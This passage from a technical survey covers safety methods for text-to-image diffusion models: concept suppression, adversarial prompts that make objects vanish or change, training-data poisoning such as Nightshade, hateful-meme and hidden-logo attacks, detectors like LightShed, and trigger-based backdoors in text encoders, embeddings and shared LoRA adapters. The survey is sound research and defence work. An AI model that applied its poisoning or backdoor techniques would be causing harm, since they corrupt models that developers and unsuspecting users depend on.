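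Developers train fast models to imitate a slower model in a few steps, and *VSF* (2025) notes that these models generally run without classifier-free guidance. This is equivalent to setting $w=1$, so the negative prompt drops out of the formula. Applying guidance anyway tends to blend the wanted and unwanted pictures. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead works inside the attention layers, where it subtracts only the part of the unwanted signal that is orthogonal to the wanted prompt. *PP-CFG* (2026) changes the training of the fast model so that it still accepts a negative prompt, with one pass through the network per step.

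### Removing a direction from the prompt embedding

A safeguard can also remove the concept before the denoiser starts. *SAFREE* (2024) represents an unwanted concept as a subspace of the embedding space and projects suspicious tokens out of it. For a single direction $b$ of length one, projection is

$$p'=p-(b\cdot p)\,b$$

where $p$ is a token's vector. In the earlier two-number example, "medieval" lay along the first number, so projection would turn a medieval church at (0.5, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). The ordinary church was at (0.1, 0.6), so projection also removes the little that it had in common with medieval ones. *SAFREE* leaves all other tokens alone. It doesn't simply delete the suspicious ones, because that breaks up the sentence and makes the images worse, especially when the prompt was harmless to begin with.

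Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, use a learned replacement instead of a projection. They had a language model write unsafe terms and GPT-4 supply a harmless counterpart for each, such as "saved" for "killed". They then fitted a matrix $W$ that moves the embedding of each unsafe term close to that of its counterpart. During generation, a small classifier checks the words and short phrases of the prompt, and the software changes only the embeddings it flags:

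$$e'=\lambda We+(1-\lambda)e$$

The strength $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every prompt.

The main test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images. Two image classifiers together flagged 30.2% of the images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 5.2% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting and 4.5% with SteerDiff, a small gain over the older method. The results for sexual content are hard to reconcile, because SteerDiff's figure is 6.9% in one comparison and 16.3% in another with the same 46.3% baseline. Against prompts that researchers had optimised to get past safeguards, SteerDiff failed in 7.5% of cases for one attack method and in 25% to 29% for three others.

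SteerDiff probably also changes many prompts that need no change. Its classifier flagged 99.8% of the I2P prompts, although the unmodified model produced inappropriate images in only 30% of cases. It flagged almost no ordinary captions. Likewise, removing Van Gogh's style left images in other artists' styles unchanged, because the classifier did not flag those prompts. It would probably miss a prompt that described Van Gogh's brushwork without naming him.

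Zhang, He and Chen acknowledge that a fixed strength may overcorrect borderline prompts. *InGuard* (2026) sets the strength for each token separately. It replaces one token at a time, re-encodes the prompt and measures how much that token contributed to the unwanted concept.

### Steering what cross-attention writes

The output of a cross-attention layer is specific to each patch of the picture, so a safeguard that acts there can treat Snoopy differently from the lawn he is standing on. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, ran 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned Snoopy. They averaged the cross-attention outputs over all patches and subtracted the average without Snoopy from the average with him. This gives a normalised steering vector $s$ for each layer and step. During generation, the software changes the output $c$ for each patch to

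$$c'=c-\max(\beta\,(s\cdot c),\,0)\,s$$

The product $s\cdot c$ measures how much of the concept the patch contains. It was high in the patches that formed Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog.

CASteer uses $\beta=2$, which turns an amount of 0.3 into -0.3 and keeps the vector's length the same. Without the maximum in the formula, the same step would also turn -0.3 into 0.3, adding the concept to patches where the amount was negative. The results fit this explanation. In images generated from the I2P prompts, a nudity detector counted 646 exposed body parts (including feet, bellies and armpits) for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12 for CASteer without the maximum, and 7 for CASteer with it. The count for the best competing method was 18.

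Broader categories of content were harder to suppress. When Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for hate, violence, self-harm and four other categories into one, the share of flagged images fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%. When they suppressed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o attributed 25% of the images to him, down from 95%, while its accuracy on other painters fell from 95% to 86%. CASteer also suppressed Mickey Mouse when the prompt described him indirectly as "a mouse from Disneyland", whereas two methods that train the model to forget a concept failed on this prompt.

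### Choosing the moment and the region

Kil and colleagues return to the noise estimate but divide each broad concept into families. Violence, for example, splits into blood, brutal acts and weapons. Each family has a set of keywords and example images, together with harmless counterparts. The correction starts once the direction of the current prompt's prediction is similar enough to that of the unwanted concept. Attention maps then assign each affected region to one family $f$, and the software computes

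$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon+s_h\sum_f M_f\odot\left(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\right)$$

where $M_f$ is the family's mask, $s_h$ is the strength, and the two $d$ terms are the directions of the harmless counterpart and the harmful content. The image therefore moves towards something specific, such as a clothed person, as well as away from nudity.

Kil and colleagues had a vision-language model classify the images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images classified as safe or partly unsafe.

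| Method | 1,000 prompts optimised to elicit nudity | Seven I2P categories, one at a time | All seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.9% | 35.0% | not applicable |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 49.0% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFREE | 75.4% | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| Kil and colleagues | 84.2% | 73.6% | 73.1% |

The advantage is large and persisted when the method suppressed all seven categories together. The method also raised the average on Stable Diffusion 3 from 41% to 65%. Part of the gain comes from dividing concepts into families, since using one average direction per concept lowered the score from 73.6% to 67.6%. However, partly unsafe images count as successes, and the model's labels matched human ones in only 83% of cases (70% for harassment). Users must also assemble keywords and tune the method for every new concept.

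Results from different studies of suppression are hard to compare. At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion let through only 5% of images in the SteerDiff tests, but only 39.5% of its images passed in the tests by Kil and colleagues, who used a different judge and the 60 most toxic prompts in each category. They also counted irrelevant images separately, which matters because one method that edits the weights produced no full nudity on 79 prompts, but 46% of its images were irrelevant, for example because they no longer contained a recognisable person.

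### Deleting a word leaves its content behind

Li and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a man without glasses", and most of the men wore glasses. An object detector's score for glasses over 1,000 images was 0.82 out of 1. Blanking the vector for "glasses" after the text encoder had run did not remove the glasses, because the encoder had already copied information about glasses into the end markers and padding. Blanking only the end markers and padding did not remove them either. Blanking both the word and these positions did, but it often changed other parts of the picture.

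Their own method puts the vector for "glasses" and all the end-marker vectors into one matrix. Content that these vectors share shows up in the matrix's largest singular values, and the method shrinks each singular value $\sigma$ to

$$\hat\sigma=e^{-\sigma}\sigma$$

This turns a value of 5 into 0.03 but a value of 0.1 into 0.09, so the shared content almost disappears while smaller differences remain. On its own, this lowered the detector's score only from 0.45 to 0.37 across 100 captions with a randomly chosen unwanted object. The score fell to 0.13 when the team also optimised the embedding during the first 20 steps, which weakened attention to the unwanted object and preserved attention to the rest. A plain negative prompt scored 0.14 but changed the picture more. The optimisation takes about half a minute per image.

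That method needs to know which word to suppress. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompts that never name the concept. It uses a language model to write related words and sentences, computes the concept's subspace from their encoded tokens, and removes that subspace from every token in the user's prompt. This also removes content that has leaked into apparently unrelated words. The altered tokens gave poor image detail, so a further optimisation moves them back towards the original prediction without restoring anything in the concept's subspace.

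Glasses can appear in an image even when the user avoids leakage by leaving the word "glasses" out of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that the prompt "a man" often produced glasses, partly because many training photographs of men show glasses that the captions don't mention.

### When one concept brings another

Two concepts are entangled when the model associates them so strongly that it almost never draws one without the other. Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*, use Charlie Chaplin as their main example, because Stable Diffusion gives him a moustache even when the user explicitly excludes it. Weakening the word "moustache" doesn't help, since the words "Charlie Chaplin" themselves receive strong attention in the area above his lip.

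Koh and colleagues therefore change the vector for "Charlie Chaplin". They take the embedding of "moustache" as a delta vector $\delta$ and subtract some of it from the name's vector $e_w$. Because the value matrix in cross-attention is linear, this subtracts the moustache's visual features directly:

$$(e_w-\alpha\delta)W_V=e_wW_V-\alpha\,\delta W_V$$

Applying the subtraction everywhere could alter the rest of the picture, so the method inserts an extra token next to the name and gives it two different vectors. The key, which determines where the token acts, is the name plus the moustache, and the value, which determines what the token contributes, is the name minus the moustache. The extra token then competes with the name for attention in the patches where the moustache would appear, and supplies a face without one.

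To test this, the team collected ten pairs that Stable Diffusion nearly always draws together, including a bed with a pillow, a camera with a lens and a shirt with buttons, and generated 100 images for each. The delta vector method lowered a detector's score for the unwanted item from 0.31 to 0.11, while a negative prompt lowered it to 0.27. The method by Li and colleagues raised it to 0.39, possibly because it needs the unwanted word in the prompt, as in "a bed without a pillow". In a study with 50 participants, people chose the delta vector method 86% of the time.

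Suppressing a concept is even harder in models that a user has trained on a few pictures of one subject. If those pictures show a particular dog wearing glasses, the model learns the glasses as part of the dog. The ordinary word vector for "glasses" removed them less cleanly and changed the dog. Koh and colleagues instead optimised a delta vector from a picture of the subject with the glasses marked, and 73% of participants preferred the results.

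When two concepts are entangled, it is also unclear what successful suppression would look like. Cameras normally have lenses, for example, and one competing method removed the lens by removing the whole camera.

### Making a requested object vanish

Zhuang and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could suppress an ordinary object by adding five characters to the prompt. The attacker needed only the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 used a published CLIP encoder, so the team could search for the characters on their own computer without generating a single image. The search looks for an altered prompt $x'$ whose embedding differs as much as possible from that of the original prompt $x$:

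$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\left(E(x)\odot I,\ E(x')\odot I\right)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, $E$ is the text encoder and $I$ is a binary mask that selects dimensions of the embedding. With a mask of all ones, the whole picture may change. To remove only the young man from "a snake and a young man", the team encoded ten sentences with and without "a young man" and kept only the dimensions in which the difference between the two embeddings had the same sign for all ten sentences.

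Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on 20 prompts, with ten images each. It lowered the average CLIP score between the image and the targeted object from 0.229 to 0.186, while random characters lowered it only to 0.223. The drop from the attack is about as large as the standard deviation between images (0.04), so the attack worked on average but not dependably.

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) altered prompts so that the model replaced the requested object with a different one they had chosen. They excluded words closely related to the target so that a keyword filter would find nothing. They tested 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ten targets, such as a pizza, a tractor or a panda. The target appeared in 0.1% of images from the original prompts, 18% after they added five words, and 26% after they replaced words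 other than nouns.

The text encoder explains much of this. Some added words were linked to the target through another language or an indirect association that the encoder had learned but the filter didn't cover. When CLIP's text encoder classified the whole altered prompt as the target, the target appeared within ten images for 67% of prompts, compared with 22% for altered prompts overall. The first denoising step also mattered. For 84% of successful prompts with one added word, the researchers could recognise the new object in the first attention map. This agrees with the earlier finding that the prompt determines an image's overall shape in the first steps.

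Both studies tested older models that encode the prompt with CLIP alone, so the results give little evidence about models that use a large language model as their text encoder. Later studies made such altered prompts a standard test for safeguards and added metaphors, which imply the content without naming it. Kil and colleagues found that comparing the partly generated picture with example images helped against such indirect prompts. Without this comparison, their method's average score on the seven I2P categories fell from 73.6% to 65.0%. But a safeguard against nudity or violence won't stop an attacker from removing a bicycle, because the resulting picture contains nothing forbidden.

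### Leaving the suppression step out

All the safeguards in this section can run as an extra step around the model. SteerDiff sits between the text encoder and the denoiser, and Safe Latent Diffusion changes the guidance calculation. A hosted service can enforce such a step, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

Gaintseva and colleagues describe a way to build their safeguard into the weight file. In SDXL and SANA, each cross-attention layer ends with a plain matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, so a developer can replace it with

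$$W'_{\text{out}}=(I-ss^\top)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. The new matrix removes the concept's direction at every step without extra computation. A fixed matrix can't check whether a patch contains the concept, however, so this version loses the maximum that gave CASteer its best results. It is also no longer suppression but a permanent edit of the model, and it affects only people who use the edited file. If the developer has already released the original weights, anyone with a copy can go on using them.

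## Changing what a word depicts by poisoning training data

Unlike steering and suppression, data poisoning needs no access to the model. An attacker plants images and captions for a developer to collect, and the model changes when the developer trains on them. If the attacker wants to turn dogs into cats, the trained model draws cats for "a dog running in snow", "a large dog driving a car" and almost any other prompt that mentions a dog. Ordinary prompts are enough to produce the effect, whereas a backdoor acts only when the prompt contains a trigger.

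### Few training images concern any one word

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that the size of the whole training collection is the wrong measure of how hard a text-to-image model is to poison, because an attacker who targets "dog" competes only with the images that teach the model about dogs. The common assumption had been that these models had too much training data to poison. Attacks on image classifiers often have to corrupt 5% to 20% of the data, and even 1% of a web-scale collection is millions of images.

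They counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. A model also learns about dogs from captions that mention puppies, so they counted again, including words with similar CLIP embeddings. This raised the figure for "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, but "anime" only from 0.027% to 0.036%.

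Even so, 240,000 images would probably outweigh a few hundred planted ones if the model learned from all of them in one run. But developers often update a finished model on a smaller batch of new data, as happened between several versions of Stable Diffusion. Shan and colleagues used batches of 100,000 images, in which only about 100 captions would mention a dog.

They first tried the simplest possible poison, pictures of cats with captions about dogs. After an update that included 1,000 such pairs, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd drew the wrong concept more than 90% of the time. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture. But developers can easily find mismatched pairs. A filter that compares each picture with its caption caught 89% of them, though it also flagged 10% of clean pairs.

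### How Nightshade works

Nightshade, built by Shan and colleagues, produces poisoned images that such a filter mostly misses. They intended it as a deterrent. Artists can use opt-out lists or instructions to web crawlers to ask companies not to train on their work, but companies don't have to comply, and nobody can reliably check whether they do. If enough artists run their pictures through Nightshade before posting them, a company that scrapes the pictures anyway risks damaging its model. The team released the tool as a free app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days.

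The same laboratory had earlier released Glaze, which protects an artist's style from someone who retrains a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. Glaze is designed for cases where most of those pictures have been treated with it. Nightshade has to work when poisoned pictures are a tiny minority, and it targets the base model, so any damage affects everyone who uses that model.

A Nightshade picture looks like a dog to a person and has a caption about a dog, but the model's image encoder represents it as something like a cat. To make one, the software chooses a photograph whose caption is mainly about a dog and has a text-to-image model generate a typical picture of a cat. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph:

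$$\min_\delta\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

Here $x$ is the dog photograph, $x^a$ is the cat picture, $F$ is the image encoder of an openly available model, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. The developer's model is then trained on the word "dog" paired with features that resemble a cat's.

Each of these poisoned pictures has more influence than an ordinary training image because they all push the weights in the same direction. Real photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and their captions mention many other things, so their effects on the weights partly cancel.

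### How much poison it takes and how far it spreads

Shan and colleagues tested 91 objects and 30 styles. About 50 poisoned images produced a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. An attack counted as successful if a CLIP classifier assigned the picture to any concept other than the requested one, so when the prompt asked for a dog, either a cat or a badly distorted dog could count. With more than 100 poisoned images, however, SDXL drew the intended substitute. Pictures that still passed as the right concept were often deformed, such as a dog with six legs. After 25 poisoned images, participants in a user study considered only 40% of these pictures usable.

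These low numbers depend on the size of the update. For a smaller model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept, and the number needed grew in proportion as clean images were added. If that ratio held at a larger scale, a concept with 240,000 related images would need about 4,800 poisoned ones. That is a small fraction of the whole collection, but more than one artist is likely to supply.

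The damage also spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned images for one concept, SDXL failed on 85% of pictures of that concept and 76% of those for its closest neighbours in the text embedding space. The failure rate was 22% for more distant words and 5% for unrelated ones, and the latter is within the normal error rate of a clean model. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" or "husky" in a prompt therefore doesn't avoid the poison. Some of the damage spreads through associations that embedding distance doesn't capture. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted prompts for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but did not affect Van Gogh's style.

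Separate attacks can coexist in one model. After one attack redirected "dog" to cats and another redirected "fantasy art" to impressionism, a prompt with both terms produced an impressionist cat. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each made SDXL worse even on prompts that nobody had targeted. Its CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.24, and with 500 concepts it fell to 0.21, close to the 0.20 of random noise. The 250 attacks together used 25,000 poisoned images, which makes the decline less surprising. If the clean part of the update was again 100,000 images, there was one poisoned image for every four clean ones, as high a ratio as older attacks on classifiers needed.

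Training a poisoned model on clean images doesn't quickly repair it. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on 500 poisoned images and then on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Shan and colleagues also tried five defences, mostly with 300 poisoned images per concept.

| Defence | What the developer does | Result against Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Loss filter | Removes images on which a clean model makes unusually large errors | Found 47% of poisoned images; attack success fell by less than 5% |
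| Caption filter | Removes images that don't fit their captions | Found 47%; attack success fell by less than 4% |
| Gradient filter | Looks for images that would change the weights in an unusual way | Found less than 32% |
| Word counts | Looks for concepts that have suddenly become more common | For over 91% of concepts, the increase was too small to stand out |
| New captions | Replaces every caption with a machine-written one | Attack success fell by less than 6% |

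The first three filters also flagged 10% of clean images. Finding half of the poisoned images helps little when the remaining 150 or so are enough for the attack to work. Generating new captions fails because the captioning model also labels these images "dog".

All of these results date from 2023, and SDXL was the newest model tested. Nightshade optimises each picture for one image encoder, so a newer model with a different encoder may be less affected. When Shan and colleagues built the poison with one of their four models and used it on another, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. This suggests the attack could work on later models, but not how many images it would take to poison FLUX or Qwen-Image. *Customization under Fire* (2026) still uses Nightshade as a baseline, but for poisoning adapters rather than base models.

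### Detecting and removing the poison

The filters in the table look for data that is unusual in general. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a detector on Nightshade's output. They could make as many poisoned examples as they needed because anyone can download Nightshade.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how the detector works. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed version. This one learns to ignore what the picture shows and to output only an estimate of the added change, $\hat\delta$. The software measures the entropy of $\hat\delta$, roughly how varied its values are. An untouched picture should give a nearly blank output with low entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the software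 flags the picture and subtracts the estimated change:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x_{\text{poisoned}}-\hat\delta$$

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. It would therefore miss about one poisoned image in 5,000, so an attack with 300 images would almost certainly fail. A single trained detector also recognised changes made by other protection tools, including Glaze.

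The method works because the changes are regular and closely follow the content of the picture. Martin and colleagues found that applying one protection on top of another made the changes easier to detect. Artists who use flat colours are worst off. Nightshade's developers warned that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024), and Martin and colleagues note that the changes are also easier to remove from such pictures.

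A company may not need a specialised tool to remove protective changes from images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used ordinary image-to-image models with a simple text prompt to remove the changes made by six schemes. This worked better than existing attacks designed for the purpose. Nightshade relies on the same kind of small pixel changes, so it is probably vulnerable too.

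Nightshade's developers said at its release that it was unlikely to stay future-proof. Shan and colleagues had also argued that an efficient detector would still serve artists, because companies would leave the flagged pictures out of their training data. This holds only if companies discard those pictures, and LightShed lets them clean the pictures and train on them instead. Having to process millions of images would still make scraping somewhat more expensive. The developers could also change how Nightshade alters images, but anyone could then download the new version and train a detector on it. Pictures that companies had already scraped would keep the old protection.

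### Harmless words and hateful images

Poisoning can also make a harmless prompt produce a harmful image. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 2 to generate a hateful meme from the prompt "a photo of a cat". An attacker could choose a prompt that members of a particular community are likely to type.

Twenty poisoned images were enough in every case, and five were enough in some. These numbers aren't comparable with Nightshade's, because Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process, so the poisoned images weren't mixed into a large batch of clean ones. The attacker might be a contractor who trains a model for a company, or someone who uploads an altered model for others to download.

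Filters on generated images may not catch a poisoned model's output. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker accepts one of the best-known memes in the study. Another classifier detects unsafe images with over 90% accuracy in general, but it classified only 44% of hateful memes correctly.

After Wu and colleagues poisoned one prompt, other prompts also began to produce the meme, similar to the spread that Shan and colleagues found. The effect was stronger for prompts closer in meaning to the targeted one. This spread helps artists who use Nightshade, because users can't avoid the poison by rewording their prompts, but it also means that a company testing the model on ordinary prompts may notice a secret attack.

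Wu and colleagues therefore added to the attack a clean-up step that teaches the model to draw normal pictures again for a chosen related prompt. An attacker can't list every affected prompt, but the repair spreads to similar prompts just as the damage does, so someone who tests a downloaded model with a few prompts obviously related to the poisoned word could miss the attack. The researchers measured the side effects by comparing pictures for 2,000 ordinary captions with real photographs. For one meme, the clean-up avoided 82% of the deterioration that the basic attack caused.

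### A logo that no prompt mentions

Poisoning can also work without targeting a word. Jang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then added the toy to every picture it drew, even when the prompt was "a cozy campfire scene". It had learned to treat the toy as a normal part of any picture, as with the uncaptioned glasses in photographs of men.

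*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect for advertising. An attacker hides a company's logo in a collection of attractive pictures and shares the collection online. A model trained on the collection puts the logo on backpacks, mugs and walls. The attacker's software finds a natural place for the logo by making repeated slight edits to each picture until the logo appears somewhere. It then redraws only that spot in the original, in the picture's own style, and leaves the caption unchanged.

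The team tested the attack on SDXL with eight invented logos and two datasets, one of high-quality general images and one of tarot cards. They then used a detector to check for the logo in 100 generated pictures per test.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, general dataset | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
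| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The attack therefore needs a large share of the training data, which makes it unrealistic against a base model that a company trains on much of the web. It suits small datasets that one person prepares and many people download. Targeting a single concept requires altering far less data. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, they altered 5% of the dataset, and the logo appeared in 48.5% of pictures generated from prompts containing "backpack".

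The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer model than any in the Nightshade tests. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 24% of generated pictures for the general dataset and 34% for tarot cards. A user would have little reason to suspect the poisoning, since the poisoned SDXL followed prompts almost as well as one trained on the original pictures (CLIP scores of 0.313 and 0.314).

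People who looked at the altered training pictures one at a time rarely noticed the logos. GPT-4o rejected altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. When Jang and colleagues showed it several pictures together and asked about the set, it found the logo because the logo recurred across them. They consider this too expensive for large datasets and leave a cheaper method to future work. They also note that attackers could use the technique to plant hate symbols and artists could use it to watermark their collections.

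### Sabotage or self-defence

Critics have called Nightshade sabotage since its release. DailyAI reports that some likened it to a cyberattack, and Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reports a comparison with "illegal" hacking. The developers replied that they want to make unlicensed data expensive enough that companies pay for licences, not to break models. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said on a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

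This reply is hard to reconcile with the team's own experiments, which show how many attacks it takes to ruin SDXL. Zhao also told Document Journal (2023) that the risk to companies was "by design". But a deterrent has to threaten some damage, and the self-defence argument is reasonable as long as companies can avoid that damage. A company that licenses all its pictures directly from artists can avoid it. One that scrapes the web but respects opt-outs has less control, because it may collect a poisoned picture that someone has reposted. If the poison works, it also harms users who had no part in collecting the data.

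Courts are still deciding when training on scraped pictures violates copyright. Even so, an artist who alters their own work before posting it has a much stronger case than an advertiser who hides logos in a dataset and presents it as clean to people who accept it in good faith. The artist deceives only those who take the picture for training.

Nightshade may also give artists too much confidence. One artist told Scientific American that such tools had brought some peace of mind, but experts warned in the same article that they are no long-term solution. An artist who trusts the protection may post work they would otherwise keep offline. When the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, Foerster said that researchers must tell creatives they are still at risk. Her team shares its code only on request and for research, and says on the LightShed website that it wants to help artists get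 tools that can withstand such attacks.

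## Backdoors that change a concept on a cue

A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model draw something a prompt would not normally produce, but only when the prompt contains a trigger. A backdoored model might draw a zebra for "a beautiful dog on a beach" but normal dogs when the trigger is absent, so a user who tries out the model first will probably not notice the change. Nightshade's poison is not a backdoor in this sense, because it spoils ordinary prompts about dogs.

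In symbols, let $G_0$ be the original model, $G$ the altered one, $p$ a prompt without the trigger, $p\oplus\tau$ the same prompt with the trigger $\tau$ added, and $p^*$ a prompt that asks for the attacker's target. Then

$$G(p\oplus\tau)\approx G_0(p^*),\qquad G(p)\approx G_0(p)$$

Researchers measure the first condition by the attack success rate, the share of pictures from triggered prompts that show the target. They measure the second with general measures of image quality, such as CLIP score and FID. Both conditions hold only approximately, so "normal output" is a matter of degree.

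Many harmless files also meet both conditions. Suppose an artist trains an adapter on her own watercolours and explains on the download page that including the made-up word "inkfern" in a prompt makes the model paint in her style. Without the word, the model draws much as before. Users know about the trigger and download the file because of it. Whether a file that meets the two conditions is an attack depends on whether users know about the trigger and what it does. Software that checks only for the conditions could flag the artist's adapter, so someone would still have to compare the trigger with the documentation.

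### Where an attacker can plant one

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points between the prompt and the picture. Rickrolling, a 2023 attack, alters the text encoder so that a prompt with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a prompt for the target, while other prompts keep their old embeddings. The trigger can be a Cyrillic "о", which looks just like the Latin letter, so a user could copy it from someone else's prompt without noticing. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes IBA, a later attack on the text encoder whose trigger is the prompt's grammatical structure, which leaves no odd character or word for a filter to find.

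EvilEdit rewrites the cross-attention matrices that turn text into keys and values, and it needs no training images. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a version that gives "beautiful dog" the same keys and values as "zebra". BadT2I instead retrains the model on altered pictures whose captions contain the trigger, which can be an invisible character or a bland sentence such as "I like this photo."

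Textual inversion is an easier way to plant a backdoor, because it already links a new word to a few photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, kept the procedure and changed only the photographs, pairing the name "beautiful car" with pictures of a particular dog. The software adds "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single new entry with its own embedding, so "beautiful" and "car" keep their usual meanings when they appear separately.

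In the main tests, which paired a made-up word with "car" or "fridge", this attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. It barely degraded ordinary pictures, because the denoiser's weights stay the same and the new embedding has no effect unless the prompt contains the trigger. A classifier recognised ordinary pictures of seven kinds of object at least 99% of the time on average, about as often as it recognised a clean model's pictures.

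The same idea worked badly with DreamBooth, a personalisation method that retrains the denoiser and uses words already in the dictionary. Success ranged from 44% to 100%, depending on the trigger and the target. The classifier also recognised only 6% to 43% of ordinary pictures, depending on the object. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict in training between drawing a dog for the trigger phrase and still treating "car" as a car.

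They consider the textual inversion backdoor hard to find because a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which are new. But an open model's original dictionary is public, so comparing it with the victim's copy would reveal every addition. An added entry made of two ordinary words would be an obvious one to test. This check would not find Rickrolling or EvilEdit, which don't change the dictionary.

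### A backdoor in a shared adapter

BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling all require the victim to download a compromised model. But people also add adapters to models they already trust, and popular adapters reach hundreds of thousands of downloads. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MasqLoRA, an attack that puts the backdoor in the adapter. The adapter works as described, for example by drawing a certain kind of car, but produces a cat when the user types "cool car".

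The team trained an ordinary adapter on a mixture of normal pictures and pictures with the wrong object for the trigger phrase, but the trigger worked only 5.4% of the time. The text encoder gives "a car" and "a cool car" very similar embeddings, and a low-rank correction has few parameters, so it is hard to make the model respond to the two phrases in completely different ways. MasqLoRA instead trains the adapter to move the trigger's text embedding away from "car" and towards "cat". This makes the denoiser's task easier, because it can already draw a cat.

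Lyu and colleagues redirected "cool car" to a cat, a dog and a plane in turn. For each target, they generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without, and used the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the attack had worked. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Model or attack | Attack success | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0% | 33.1 |
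| Clean adapter | 0% | 32.4 |
| BadT2I | 75.2% | 28.5 |
| Personalisation attack | 82.5% | 27.4 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3% | 28.3 |
| Ordinary adapter trained on mixed pictures | 5.4% | 32.3 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 31.4 |

MasqLoRA lowered the CLIP score by about one point compared with a clean adapter, a drop that a user would be unlikely to notice. On SDXL, it succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered the score by 0.6 points.

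The figures for the older attacks are less certain. When Wang and colleagues ran EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it succeeded only 46.8% of the time, while BadT2I succeeded every time. The two teams used different model versions and targets, which may explain part of the gap.

MasqLoRA was less reliable in adapters for art styles. In tests on adapters for six styles, hidden triggers for six kinds of disturbing content, including gore and self-harm, succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. Loading several adapters at once, as users often do, weakened the attack and also made ordinary pictures worse. With four backdoored style adapters loaded together, success fell from 81.4% to 65.5% and the CLIP score from 30.6 to 23.4. Object backdoors still succeeded 91.6% of the time with four adapters loaded.

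Lyu and colleagues built all these files themselves and did not measure how common such adapters are on sharing sites. They also propose an audit that measures how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then again with the adapter loaded. A clean adapter changed the similarity only slightly, while the backdoored one reduced it sharply when the word was "cool". The auditor has to guess which words to test, and the team suggests starting with common words that might appear next to the adapter's main subject. An attacker who knew this could choose a rarer word, though fewer users would then type it by accident.

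### Backdoors that protect

The publisher of a file can use the same mechanism to restrict what people do with it. In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider someone who shares a learned embedding of the Eiffel Tower but doesn't want it used for fake news pictures of the tower burning. The publisher trains the embedding to produce a red teapot when a prompt combines it with "on fire", while still allowing requests such as an app icon of the tower. The restriction is part of the embedding, so it works even when the user runs an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion.

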